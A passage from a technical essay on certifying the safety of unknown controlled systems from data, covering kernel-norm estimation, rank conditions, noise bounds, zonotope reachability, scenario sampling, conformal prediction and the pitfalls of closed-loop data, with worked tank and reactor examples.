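Part of this success comes from estimating separate norms for small regions around the trials, because the norm over the whole range can be unnecessarily large. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its state by a at every step. The state slowly shrinks when a = 0.9999 and grows without limit when a = 1.0001, so a tiny change of setting can greatly change the score. Such changes often happen at the edge of the safe region. This makes a local norm attractive, but it also casts doubt on the assumption about random curves, because safe trials come from the side of the edge where the score changes gently, and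 curves that fit them may barely show how steeply it changes on the other side.

Wenzel and colleagues take a different approach, which uses increasingly fine grids of noise-free readings. Each finer grid gives a curve s with a norm at least as large as before, and these norms approach the true one from below. The squared norms satisfy

‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖f − s‖²

so the unknown part is the norm of the error f − s. If f is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, this norm shrinks at least as fast as a fixed power of the covering radius, an effect known as superconvergence. One version of the method fits a curve to the growing values of ‖s‖² and extrapolates to an infinitely fine grid. A second version estimates how fast the changes from one grid to the next are shrinking, and adds up all the changes still to come to give an upper limit.

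The theory about infinitely fine grids is rigorous, but the algorithms apply it to finite data, so Wenzel and colleagues call them partly heuristic. They report that the second version always gave an upper limit in their tests, but their table contains an exception. For the function sin 2πx between −1 and 1, with the exponential kernel, the supposed upper limit is 4.49873 and the true norm is 4.49880. Such a small error would hardly matter in practice, but it shows that the algorithm only estimates the norm and doesn't guarantee an upper limit.

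The error can be larger if the function has details finer than the grid. For the tank with a spike at 0.55, every grid that misses the spike gives a norm of at most about 1.03. Extrapolating from these grids would probably also give a value close to 1.03, while the true norm is 1.59. The method therefore assumes not only the extra smoothness but also that the grids are already fine enough to show the trend that continues as they are refined indefinitely.

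It also requires noise-free readings that are safe to take anywhere, and it needs so many that it currently works only with a few input dimensions. The tests used up to 513 points in one dimension and 6,561 in two. These conditions rule out most tuning on a real machine, but they can be met when replacing a slow controller with a fast approximation, because the slow controller can be evaluated safely on a computer. Wenzel and colleagues try this with a controller for a chemical reactor. They estimate a norm of about 46 and use it to bound the error of an approximation built from 50 points. The bound held at all the points they checked on a 100 by 100 grid.

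### Unknown length scales

A value of B means little without the kernel it belongs to, because the same function can have a norm of 10 under one length scale and an infinite norm under another. Users usually choose the length scale that makes the data most probable. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (Capone, Lederer and Hirche, 2021) explains that a small data set may fit both short and long length scales well. If the chosen length scale is too long, σ grows too slowly away from the data and the error bars are too narrow.

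Capone and colleagues start with a probability distribution over length scales, update it with the data, and find a range from ℓ₁ to ℓ₂ that contains the true value with high probability. They then use σ for the shortest length scale, ℓ₁, which gives the widest error bars after scaling. For one input dimension, the error is at most

√(ℓ₂/ℓ₁) · (b + 2‖y‖/σₙ) · σ(x)

where b is the largest multiplier needed for any single length scale in the range, ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of squared readings, and σₙ is the standard deviation of the noise. The term with ‖y‖ covers the difference between the predictions that different length scales would give. It can be huge. For the tank's eleven readings with a noise level of 0.02, it is about 286, or 24 if the engineer first subtracts the average reading. Capone and colleagues suggest replacing it with a smaller value when the predictions for different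 length scales turn out to be close. In their experiments, the bound did much better than ordinary Gaussian process error bars.

The method does not require a known length scale, but it assumes that the length scale was drawn from the user's prior distribution and the function from the Gaussian process with that length scale. Capone and colleagues make this assumption because they see no obvious way to narrow down the length scales for a fixed function with a bounded norm.

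*Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues, 2022) learns the Gaussian process's settings from data on related tasks. This can suit a factory with many similar machines, but it assumes that the next machine resembles the earlier ones. *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2025) gives a new error bound for normally distributed noise, which addresses the width of the error bars. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2026) observes that Gaussian processes remain a common way to decide which settings are safe.

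Another option is to accept some unsafe trials. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) describes SafeOpt's assumptions as strict and considers how to limit the number of unsafe trials. This is reasonable for a robot that falls onto a soft mat, where each failure does little harm, but not for deep brain stimulation.

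## Known structure and bounded noise

A limit on slope or on the kernel norm leaves the form of the response open, so an analysis based on it needs readings throughout the state space. An engineer who knows the form may need only a few. Suppose a system with one state and one input follows

x⁺ = ax + bu

and only the numbers a and b are unknown. The engineer records two transitions without noise. In the first, x = 1 and u = 0 lead to 0.9, so a = 0.9. In the second, x = 0.9 and u = 1 lead to 1.31. Since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, b must be 0.5. These two transitions determine the response to every state and input, however far from the recorded ones.

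If the engineer had left u at 0 in the second step, the next state would have been 0.81. The engineer would have calculated a = 0.9 again and learned nothing about b, even after ten thousand more transitions with u = 0.

### The rank condition

With n state variables and m inputs, the rule becomes x⁺ = Ax + Bu, where the matrices A and B have n(n + m) unknown entries in total. The engineer writes the input and state of each transition as one column and puts the columns side by side in a matrix. Noise-free data determine A and B if and only if this matrix has rank n + m, meaning that n + m of its columns are linearly independent. In the example, the columns (0, 1) and (1, 0.9) are independent. With u = 0 in both steps, the columns are (0, 1) and (0, 0.9), and the second is 0.9 times the first. Data recorded under a fixed controller u = Kx also fail to determine A and B, because the input is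 a linear function of the state and the rank therefore cannot exceed n.

If a drone with twelve state variables and four inputs responded linearly, sixteen suitable transitions would be enough, whereas a grid with ten cells per state variable needed a trillion readings. Some conclusions don't even require full-rank data. For example, van Waarde and colleagues established controllability from data that left two of the six matrix entries undetermined.

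An engineer usually wants to know before the experiment that the inputs will produce full rank. Two steps with inputs 0 and 1 are not always enough. If the system starts at x = 0, it is still at 0 when the second input arrives, so the data determine b but not a. A persistently exciting input avoids this problem because it varies enough for the data to determine every part of a linear system. To check an input signal, the engineer slides a window of L steps along it and writes the window's contents at each position as a column of a matrix. The signal is persistently exciting of order L if this matrix has full row rank, mL.

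*Formulas for Data-driven Control* (De Persis and Tesi, 2019) restates a theorem by Willems and colleagues that the rank condition holds from any starting state if the system is controllable and the input is persistently exciting of order n + 1. For the system with one state, the inputs 0, 1, 0 are enough because the windows (0, 1) and (1, 0) are independent. A constant input fails because all its windows are the same. Persistent excitation of this order takes at least (m + 1)n + m steps, which is 3 for this system and 64 for the drone.

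### Predicting directly from the record

Willems and colleagues published a further result in 2005, now known as the fundamental lemma. It applies to a controllable linear system whose recorded input is persistently exciting of order n + t. The t-step sequences of inputs and outputs that the system can produce are then exactly the weighted sums of t-step stretches of the recorded data, so the data can replace the model.

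A one-step version works for the two transitions above. To predict what follows x = 2 and u = 1, the engineer looks for weights that give a weighted sum of 2 for the recorded states and 1 for the recorded inputs. Applying these weights, 1.1 and 1, to the recorded next states gives 1.1 × 0.9 + 1.31 = 2.3, the same value as the model gives with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5.

De Persis and Tesi extend this to closed loops. Suppose the engineer is considering the controller u = −x. At x = 1 it sets u = −1, and combining the recorded transitions with weights 1.9 and −1 gives this state and input. The same weights give the next state, 1.9 × 0.9 − 1.31 = 0.4, so the engineer knows the closed loop would be x⁺ = 0.4x without running the controller on the machine. In general, for a controller u = Kx, the weights form a matrix G that satisfies XG = I and UG = K, where X and U hold the recorded states and inputs.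 The closed loop is then x⁺ = X₊Gx, where X₊ holds the recorded next states.

The weights can also serve as the unknowns in a search for a controller. De Persis and Tesi write the search as a linear matrix inequality, a type of condition that standard software solves efficiently. They prove that every solution gives a stabilising controller and that every stabilising controller of the form u = Kx corresponds to a solution. In a simulation of an unstable chemical reactor with four states and two inputs, 15 time steps were enough to find a stabilising controller. For the related problem of finding an optimal controller, their answer differed by about 10⁻⁷ from one calculated with the true model.

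### What the word "linear" leaves out

These results need more than linearity:

- A and B stay the same over time.
- The engineer knows the number of state variables, or an upper limit on it.
- Sensors measure every state variable, or the analysis uses long enough stretches of inputs and outputs in place of the state.
- The system is controllable, if the engineer relies on persistent excitation to get full rank.
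- The readings contain no noise.

The rank condition does not test any of them. It shows only that the data would determine A and B if the system were linear. In the tank's table, a straight line fits the readings at 0 and 0.1 perfectly, as one would for any two points. At x = 1 this line predicts 1.20, but the tank's reading is 0.88. An error in the assumed structure affects every prediction, including those far from the data.

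### Adding a noise bound

Now suppose that a disturbance w, of size at most 0.1, enters at each step. The first transition gives 0.9 = a + w, so a lies between 0.8 and 1.0. If the engineer assumes a bound of 0.2 instead, a lies between 0.7 and 1.1, a range that includes unstable systems. With a = 1.1 and no input or further disturbances, the state grows by 10% a step and is 6.7 times as large after twenty steps. From the same reading, the engineer can rule out such growth under the bound of 0.1 but not under the bound of 0.2.

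A larger signal narrows the interval. With the same noise bound of 0.1, one transition from x = 10 determines a to within 0.01, provided the machine can operate safely there and is still linear. Repeating a step can also narrow it. If repeated steps from x = 1 give next states between 0.85 and 0.96, the lowest result implies a ≤ 0.95 and the highest implies a ≥ 0.86.

If the declared noise bound is too small, repeated experiments can rule out the real system. Suppose the repeated results lie between 0.86 and 1.05, and the engineer declares a bound of 0.1. Then a must lie between 0.95 and 0.96. With a bound of 0.15, the same results allow any value from 0.90 to 1.01. If 0.15 is the correct bound and a is really 1.01, the narrower interval excludes the real system. Using that interval and the 0.1 bound, the engineer would conclude that the state stays below about 1.51 over ten steps from x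 = 1, but it could reach 2.7.

The analysis therefore looks most precise just before the data contradict the bound. If the results had differed by more than 0.2, no value of a would have fitted them all, and the empty consistent set would have revealed the error, but a single transition can never reveal it.

### Reachable sets from noisy data

Alanwar, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data*, use a noise bound to compute reachable sets for systems with many variables. They represent sets as zonotopes. A zonotope is defined by a centre and a list of vectors, and contains every point you can reach by multiplying each vector by its own number between −1 and 1 and adding the results to the centre. In two dimensions, it is a polygon that looks the same after half a turn. Computers can add zonotopes and multiply them by matrices quickly, even in many dimensions.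 A matrix zonotope is defined the same way, but its centre and vectors are replaced by matrices.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Check that the recorded states and inputs satisfy the rank condition.
2. Subtract every noise record allowed by the declared bound from the recorded next states, and solve for A and B each time. The result is a matrix zonotope that contains every linear system consistent with the data.
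3. Start with the set of possible initial states.
4. Multiply the current set of states and inputs by the whole set of systems, and add the possible noise of the next step. Repeat for as many steps as needed.

For the system with one state, suppose a is between 0.8 and 1.0, the noise is at most 0.1, the input is 0 and x starts between 0.9 and 1.1. After one step x is between 0.62 and 1.2. Since the real system belongs to the set in step 2, its reachable states always lie inside the computed sets.

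The matrix zonotope also contains some systems that do not fit the data. A second version of the algorithm removes them by adding constraints, and a third adds side information about individual entries of A and B. Alanwar and colleagues compared all three on a simulated system with five states, using 30 transitions from three short runs. As side information, they declared that 16 of the 30 entries were within 0.001 of zero, because the system consists of parts that do not affect each other. All three versions enclosed the true reachable sets. Each version gave smaller sets than the one before but took longer. The first took less than a hundredth of a second, the second about 12 seconds and the third about 20.

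The simulation drew its noise from the declared set, so the test shows how large the computed sets are and how long they take to compute, but not how well people choose noise bounds.

Side information of this kind often comes from knowing where an input acts. The cart's brakes act on its speed, and over a step of 0.1 seconds they change its position by only about a centimetre, even when braking at 2 m/s². An engineer can declare a narrow range for the position entry of B and use the data to estimate the unknown entries.

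Sensor errors are harder to handle than disturbances to the machine. If the measured state is x + v, the error v appears in the record of one step and, multiplied by A, in the equation for the next. A bound on v is therefore not enough without some knowledge of A, which the engineer is trying to learn. Alanwar and colleagues' guaranteed method assumes a bound on the combined error, and in their simulation they calculated that bound from the true A. They also offer a practical version that needs only a bound on v. Its sets were the smallest in the test and still enclosed the true sets, but this is guaranteed only if the data contain the most extreme errors.

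Guarantees for controllers can be equally conservative. In De Persis and Tesi's simulations of the reactor, their condition for guaranteed stability held for measurement noise of around 0.0001. The controllers reliably worked with noise a hundred times larger, and more than half still worked with noise a thousand times larger. A simulation can show whether a particular controller works at that highest noise level, but an engineer with an unknown machine would have to run the controller on it to find out.

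### Polynomials and physical laws

Many systems that are nonlinear in the state are linear in their unknown coefficients. In x⁺ = c₁x + c₂x² + c₃u, for example, the engineer can treat x, x² and u as three separate known quantities, and the methods above still apply. The rank condition now applies to columns of these quantities. Data recorded only at x = 0 and x = 1 would fail this condition, because x and x² are equal at both points.

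The prediction depends heavily on the declared degree. Eleven noise-free readings determine a polynomial of degree ten or less, and the one already fitted to the tank's readings stays below 1, so the tank is safe if its response is such a polynomial. If the degree may be eleven, the engineer can add any multiple of x(x − 0.1)(x − 0.2)…(x − 1) to the curve and still match every reading. This product is not zero between readings, so the next temperature at 0.55 could be anything. Even with degree ten, a thermometer error of 0.02 could shift the fitted curve by about 0.6 near the ends of the range. The assumption works best when the degree is low and there are many more readings than coefficients. A cubic rule for the drone's sixteen variables has 969 coefficients for each state variable, so it needs at least 969 transitions, which is still far fewer than a trillion.

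*Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (Lavaei, 2025) designs safety controllers for polynomial systems with random disturbances. The user supplies a list of terms that must include every term in the real dynamics but may include extras. Lavaei argues that this requirement is generally not restrictive, because physical laws often give the form of the equations and leave only the parameters unknown. The argument is reasonable for a well-understood machine in good condition, but the equations for a working heater do not include a term for a relay that sticks.

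Lavaei also replaces the worst-case noise bound, which he notes may be violated in practice, with limits on the mean and covariance of the noise. The resulting barrier certificate gives an upper bound on the probability that the system enters a forbidden state within a fixed time. In one of his case studies, this probabilistic analysis yielded a safety controller when the worst-case analysis did not.

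The user can estimate the limits on the noise by repeating an experiment with the same starting state and inputs, then enlarge the estimates to allow for sampling error. But since the method permits any noise distribution, no fixed enlargement is certain to be enough. For example, suppose the usual noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. A disturbance of size 100 that occurs once in a million steps makes the variance five times as large, but a thousand steps would almost certainly not include one.

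### Ordered responses

A response is monotone if raising any state variable never lowers any state variable at the next step. Samari and colleagues note that this kind of ordering can replace a limit on slope.

Monotonicity can greatly reduce the number of readings needed. Suppose a building has twelve rooms, heated at constant power, and a warmer room never makes another room cooler. An engineer brings every room to its upper limit of 25 °C and runs the system for one step. If no room is then above 25 °C, no room can ever exceed the limit from a cooler starting point, as long as the weather and other outside conditions stay the same. One noise-free reading is therefore enough for a system with twelve state variables, without any limit on slope. Thermostats could break the monotonicity assumption, because they supply less heat to a warmer room.

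The tank is not monotone, because its readings rise to 0.93 and then fall. An engineer might instead assume that its response rises up to 0.6 and falls afterwards. The response would then have to be exactly 0.93 between the readings at 0.5 and 0.6, and the tank would be safe. But if the turning point could be anywhere between these readings, the spike at 0.55 would satisfy the assumption, since it also rises to a single peak and falls. The useful part of the assumption is the location of the peak, which the readings do not provide.

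### Hidden states

Sometimes the sensors do not measure the whole state. If the tank has a thick metal wall, two runs with the same water temperature and heater power can continue differently because the wall is warmer in one of them. *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (Lefringhausen, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) constructs certificates for such systems from output data alone. The user specifies a polynomial form for the dynamics and prior distributions for the parameters and the starting state.

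The algorithm repeatedly proposes parameters and a starting state, simulates the resulting outputs, and tends to keep proposals that match the recorded outputs well. This produces a sample of systems that could plausibly have generated the data. The algorithm uses part of the sample to find a candidate certificate and the rest to test it. If the candidate passes on enough test systems, it also holds for the real system with high probability.

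That probability depends on the prior. Lefringhausen and colleagues assume that the real parameters and starting state are drawn from the declared distributions, and that the algorithm's samples are independent. If the user gives a stuck relay a prior probability of zero, its probability stays zero regardless of the data. The method therefore makes up for some missing sensors by requiring the user to declare a more detailed assumption, which may be worthwhile when the engineer has records of many similar machines.

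### Correct structure can still be expensive to learn

Even when a system is linear, learning to control it can take an impractical amount of data. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) proves this with a chain of n states. The input drives only the last state, and each state passes a fraction μ < 1 of its value to the one before it. The first state keeps its value from step to step, with random noise added. It also receives μ times the second state, with either a plus or a minus sign.

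A controller can stabilize the first state only through the chain, and one designed for the wrong sign pushes that state further away, so the engineer has to learn the sign. With μ = 0.5 and ten states, an input of size 1 changes the first state by only about 0.001, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

For the general result, Tsiamis and colleagues consider all linear systems whose links are at least as strong as μ. If an algorithm is to stabilise every one of them with a probability of failure of at most δ, the number of samples N must satisfy

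Nσ² ≥ ½ (1/μ)^(2κ−2) · ((1 − μ)/μ)² · ln(1/(3δ))

Here σ² limits the average squared input, and κ, the controllability index, is the number of steps before the input can influence every state independently. For the chain, κ = n. With μ = 0.5, σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the minimum is 243 samples for five states, about 250,000 for ten and about 260 billion for twenty, which would take more than 800 years to collect at ten samples a second.

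When the data are noisy, the matrix can have full rank, and so satisfy the rank condition, even though the data contain almost no usable information about one entry. Without noise, eleven suitable transitions would be enough to determine the sign in the ten-state chain, however weak the signal. Stronger inputs help, since making the input ten times larger cuts the number of samples needed to a hundredth, but motors and heaters limit how strong the input can be.

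The theorem describes the worst system in a class, and many machines are much easier to learn. Tsiamis and colleagues also prove that the number of samples needed grows at most exponentially with κ, so learning takes relatively few samples when the input reaches every state in a few steps, as in a robot arm with a motor at each joint. This upper bound again depends on μ. If links can be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of samples is enough, so the engineer has to specify a minimum strength.

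In the chain, noise reaches only the first state. Tsiamis and colleagues left open whether stabilisation can be as hard when noise disturbs every state. Noise in every state would make the system easier to identify, because it excites the parts that the input barely reaches. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (2021) had already shown that identification alone can be hard for some classes of systems. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) answered the open question with systems that can be easy to identify but still need exponentially many samples to stabilise.

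As long as the data allow both signs, both systems remain consistent with them. No controller of this kind stabilises both, so a sound analysis with a valid noise bound produces no certificate rather than a false one.

### Nearly linear systems

Few machines are exactly linear. Suppose the real rule, with no input, is x⁺ = 0.9x + 0.1x². The state shrinks from any starting point between 0 and 1 and grows from any point above 1. An engineer who believes the system is linear records one noise-free transition, from 0.2 to 0.184, fits x⁺ = ax to it, and gets a = 0.92. The engineer concludes that the state shrinks from every starting point. At x = 1.5 the linear model predicts 1.38, but the real next state is 1.575, and the state then grows without limit.

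The engineer can fix this by declaring a limit on how far the system departs from a straight line. Suppose the engineer can guarantee that the mismatch is at most 0.1x². At x = 0.2 this is 0.004, so any a between 0.90 and 0.94 is now consistent with the reading. If the size of x is at most 0.6, the size of the next state is at most 0.94 × 0.6 + 0.036 = 0.6, so the system stays in that range. The range is smaller than the true one, which extends to 1, but the certificate is correct. If the engineer instead declares a limit of 0.05x², half the real mismatch, they would certify starting points up to 1.4 by the same calculation, although the real system grows from those above 1.

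The mismatch limit must hold across the whole range the certificate covers, not only near the data. Staying close to x = 0 during the experiment keeps the mismatch small, and De Persis and Tesi suggest treating it there as a small disturbance. But noise obscures a small signal more easily. With noise of up to 0.004, a single reading determines a to within 0.085 at x = 0.05, 0.04 at x = 0.2, and 0.104 at x = 1.

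Alanwar and colleagues show the same failure in a simulated stirred-tank chemical reactor with nonlinear dynamics. The sets computed by assuming linearity missed some states that the reactor could reach. A polynomial approximation did better. A third method fits a linear model at each step, measures how far the recorded transitions depart from it, and adds a margin for states between the data points, based on a Lipschitz constant L. It produced larger sets, intended to guarantee that no reachable state is missed for any system that satisfies the Lipschitz limit.

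Their formula adds a margin of Lδ/2, where δ is the covering radius, and this can be too small. For the tank between its readings at 0.5 and 0.6, the linear model is constant at 0.93 and δ is 0.05. With L = 2, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.98, but the upper envelope for the same L reaches 1.03 at 0.55. A margin of Lδ would cover this value. In one dimension, the formula is correct if δ means the spacing between neighbouring readings, which is twice the covering radius here.

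With the margin corrected, the method again needs a valid L and data near every state the system may visit. Alanwar and colleagues acknowledge that both L and δ are hard to determine in practice, and that the limits must hold over the reachable set, which nobody knows before the analysis. An engineer can use a larger region that certainly contains it, but this requires more data or produces wider sets. As in Milanese and Novara's method, the linear model can narrow the margin if the remainder it leaves has a small slope.

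## Where the data came from and which controller produced them

A valid limit on the slope of the system's response works equally well whether the engineer picks the readings by hand or at random. Other methods assume much less about the response and more about how the engineer collected the data. They usually assume that the samples are drawn at random from the situations the machine will meet later. These methods can need far fewer samples, but their guarantees hold only on average, and changing the controller can invalidate those guarantees.

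### The scenario approach

Suppose an engineer wants the lowest number c that the tank's next temperature never exceeds. The number c must satisfy one condition for each of infinitely many starting temperatures. The scenario approach uses only the conditions for N randomly drawn starting temperatures, so c becomes the highest next temperature in the sample. The probability that a new random start leads to a temperature above c is more than ε only if all N samples missed the hottest fraction ε of outcomes. The chance of that is (1 − ε)ᴺ, which falls below one in a million at N = 1,375 when ε = 0.01.

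A general formula covers problems with several unknown numbers. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, use it in the form

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m)

where m is the number of decision variables, the numbers that the optimisation chooses. For ε = 0.01, δ = 10⁻⁶ and six variables, it requires 3,964 samples. With confidence of at least 1 − δ over the draw, the solution then fails for at most 1% of new samples.

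The formula does not include the number of state variables. A quadratic certificate for the drone's twelve state variables has 91 coefficients, so it needs 20,964 samples, whereas the grid needed a trillion readings.

The formula requires a convex problem, in which any weighted average of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. Finding the coefficients of a polynomial certificate is a convex problem, because each recorded transition gives a linear inequality in the coefficients. In a convex problem with m unknowns, at most m samples determine the solution, just as the single hottest sample determines c. Finding a neural network certificate is generally not a convex problem, so the formula does not cover it.

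The samples must also be i.i.d., meaning independent draws from one distribution. If the engineer started the tank once and recorded 3,964 steps in a row, nearly all the readings would be about 0.891, where the temperature settles, and would contain almost no information about other temperatures. Lavaei notes that each sample should come from a separate run and that practical problems may need millions of runs, so the approach suits simulators. The methods for known structure can work from a single run.

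Even with proper sampling, the guarantee leaves out up to 1% of states, and nobody knows which ones. In the tank with a hidden band, every run ended up in that 1%. Wu and colleagues look for a set of states that the system will not leave at the next step, but they sample the whole state space uniformly, so the excluded share can be larger within that set. If the set fills a quarter of the space, all the excluded states could lie inside it, and the guarantee would then cover only 96% of the set.

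As with the earlier one-step guarantee, applying this guarantee repeatedly as the system operates does not ensure that a whole run is safe, because the 96% is a share of volume and the system does not visit states uniformly.

### From one step to all future steps

Suppose the engineer does know that the probability of failure at each step of a run is at most 1%. Over 100 steps these probabilities can add up to 100%, so the limit doesn't guarantee that any run survives. For example, if every run contains one fatal fault, at a step chosen at random from 1 to 100, each step has a 1% chance of failure and every run fails. If the 1% limit instead holds from every state, whatever happened before, the survival probabilities multiply, as in the formula from the guaranteed safe AI proposal, and at least about 37% of runs survive.

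To bring the sum down to 1%, the engineer needs ε = 0.0001 per step, which takes 396,311 samples for six variables. Alternatively, the engineer can count a whole run of 100 steps as one sample. Then 3,964 runs are enough, or 396,400 steps in total, which is almost the same amount of data. This second guarantee applies to the states that the closed loop actually visits, but only for the first 100 steps.

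In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) obtain a safety guarantee for all future time by limiting the number of risky steps. They compute a robust invariant set, which no disturbance in a declared range can push the system out of, and the system is safe for ever once inside it. If the system reaches the set within K steps, and each step goes as planned with probability at least 1 − ε, it stays safe for ever with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ.

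To bound K, the method finds a function h of the state that grows by at least a fixed factor at every step that goes as planned. For example, suppose h starts at 1 or more, grows by half at each step and cannot exceed 4 outside the invariant set. After four steps h would be above 5, so the system must have reached the set by then. With ε = 0.03, the guaranteed probability is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. The method finds h from disturbance samples, and the scenario formula gives the number of samples.

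In one simulated example with two state variables, the invariant set filled only 10% of the safe region, and a worst-case analysis could not extend it. With ε = 0.03, the new method certified about 87% of the region, with guarantees that fell from 97% for K = 1 to 63% for K = 15. From one starting state, the guarantee for all time was 94%, while an earlier method's guarantee approached zero beyond 100 steps. The choice of disturbance helped a great deal, because the disturbance could lie anywhere between −1 and 1 but had a standard deviation of only about 0.07, so the worst case assumed in the older analysis almost never happened.

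The method has four main conditions:

- The engineer knows the rule f, and it is continuous.
- The disturbances are i.i.d. and can take any value in a known, bounded set, though their distribution is unknown.
- The function h is a weighted sum of fixed functions.
- The safe region contains a robust invariant set.

The last condition is unavoidable. Wu and colleagues prove that without such a set, the system will eventually leave the safe region with probability 1 from every starting state. The first condition means that this is not black-box learning. The samples replace knowledge of how probable each disturbance is, but the part of the guarantee that holds forever comes only from the known rule and the declared range. For an unknown machine, the engineer would have to find the invariant set another way, for example with a slope limit or a known structure.

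### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts error bars around the predictions of any model. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which the engineer fits a model to one part of the data and measures its errors on the rest. If there are 99 errors, the engineer sorts them by size, takes the 95th smallest, and adds it to and subtracts it from each new prediction. The resulting interval contains the true value with probability at least 95%.

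If the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked by size with the other 99, it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of them. In general, for coverage of 1 − α with n errors ranked from smallest to largest, the engineer takes the one whose rank is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. A 95% interval therefore requires at least 19 errors. A poor model's intervals still have correct coverage, but they are wide.

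The data must be exchangeable, which means that every ordering is equally likely. This is a weaker condition than i.i.d. Suppose an engineer records 100 runs on an afternoon when the water is unusually cold, and picks one at random as the test. The errors all share the effect of the cold water, so they are exchangeable but not independent. If the heater wears out during the experiment, later errors tend to be larger and exchangeability fails.

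The 95% is also an average over the possible sets of calibration errors. With 99 errors, there is about a 2.5% chance that the engineer's set produces intervals that cover less than 90% of future cases. Using a higher rank reduces this risk. With 1,000 errors, taking the 939th smallest instead of the 901st gives 95% confidence that the coverage is at least 90%.

### Coverage on average and in each state

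Average coverage allows the misses to fall anywhere. Barber and colleagues describe a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but could be wrong for every patient under 25. Similarly, the tank's intervals could miss at every temperature in a band that makes up 5% of the starting range. An engineer whose tank always starts in that band would then get intervals that miss every time.

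The engineer would prefer 95% coverage at each temperature separately. Barber and colleagues restate a proof that, when the input is continuous, a method can guarantee this for every distribution only if its intervals have infinite average length at almost every input. This is because, as with the spike at 0.55, finite data cannot rule out a jump at the input in question.

Barber and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. An engineer can meet it by using 99.5% intervals for everyone. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would be 0.5% of all cases and at most 5% of the group. But this method needs at least 199 errors and gives very wide intervals, and they prove that no method can do substantially better. More useful intervals are possible if the requirement covers only certain groups, such as patients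 who resemble each other. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reviews other relaxations and repeats that the strict version is impossible.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) deals with data that are only roughly exchangeable. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) states its result as

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ measures how much the probabilities change when the i-th calibration case and the new case swap places. It ranges from 0, if the swap makes no difference, to 1. The engineer fixes the weights wᵢ in advance and can make them larger for recent data. With 99 equally weighted cases, each with a weight of 0.01 and dᵢ = 0.1, the guaranteed coverage falls from 95% to about 85%.

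The engineer has to declare the dᵢ, or at least an upper limit on them. This may be feasible for a heater that ages slowly, but a new controller can send the machine to completely different states. Then dᵢ is close to 1 and the formula guarantees nothing.

### Changing the controller

Suppose a system follows x⁺ = 1.2x + u, and an engineer records it under the controller u = −0.7x. Every transition then satisfies x⁺ = 0.5x. The model x⁺ = 0.5x, which ignores the input, therefore fits these data perfectly, along with any held-out data from the same controller. If the engineer switched the input off, the state would grow by 20% a step and be about six times as large after ten steps, but the model would still predict that it halves at each step.

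Such data fail the rank condition from the previous section. They fit every system of the form

x⁺ = (0.5 + 0.7b)x + bu

where b = 0 gives the model that ignores the input and b = 1 gives the real system. More data from this controller cannot narrow the choice, even if random disturbances push the state around. Random sampling and conformal prediction do not help either, because their guarantees apply to the distribution that this controller produces.

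In control engineering, closed-loop identification means fitting a model to data collected while a controller is running. Engineers often have no alternative, because an unstable machine may be too dangerous to experiment on without a controller.

The engineer can solve the problem by deliberately varying the input. If the engineer sometimes adds 0.1 to the controller's command, then at x = 1 the inputs −0.7 and −0.6 lead to x = 0.5 and x = 0.6. This gives b = 1, so the coefficient of x must be 1.2. Random disturbances make these estimates less exact. If the disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the added variations have a standard deviation of 0.05, 400 steps determine b with a standard error of about 0.1. Variations half as large disturb the machine less but require four times as many steps for the same precision.

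Causal knowledge can replace the experiment. If the motor's specification implies that b lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the coefficient of x must lie between 1.13 and 1.27, and every system in that range is unstable without the controller. Even a rough lower limit of 0.72 on b, declared as an assumption, would be enough to show that the system is unstable without the controller.

### Hidden causes of the input

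Varied inputs can still mislead if an unrecorded cause, called a hidden confounder, affects both the input and the outcome. Suppose a tank's temperature changes by u − d in one step, where u is the heating and d is the cooling from a draught. An operator who feels the draught sets u = 0.8d, but the log contains only the heating and the temperature. In every record, the temperature changes by −0.25u, so a model fitted to the log would predict that heating cools the tank, even if the inputs vary enough to satisfy the rank condition.

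Logs of human behavior are especially prone to this problem. Lavaei mentions human driving as an example of the plentiful data that cheap sensors now provide. Drivers brake because of what they see, and if the log omits what they saw, braking may appear to cause near-collisions.

Truly random variation works here too. If a coin toss decides how much the operator adds, the draught cannot have influenced the amount, and the temperature rises on average by that amount. The engineer could also install a sensor for the draught, or declare that heating never cools the tank.

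The worst-case methods from the previous section handle confounding better than ordinary regression. Regression relies on the disturbance being unrelated to the input, whereas a noise bound allows any disturbance of the permitted size, including one that the operator responds to. If the engineer sets a bound of 1 on the size of the draught's effect, the log is consistent with any effect of heating from −1.5 to 1 per unit. This range includes the true value, 1, so the analysis is still sound. But the range includes both negative and positive values, so the engineer can't tell whether heating warms the tank, and no amount of further data from the same operator would narrow the range.

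### How much old data can reveal about a new controller

Offline reinforcement learning aims to evaluate or improve a controller using only a fixed record of data, often produced by other controllers. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) prove in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that this can require an infeasible amount of data even under conditions that look favourable.

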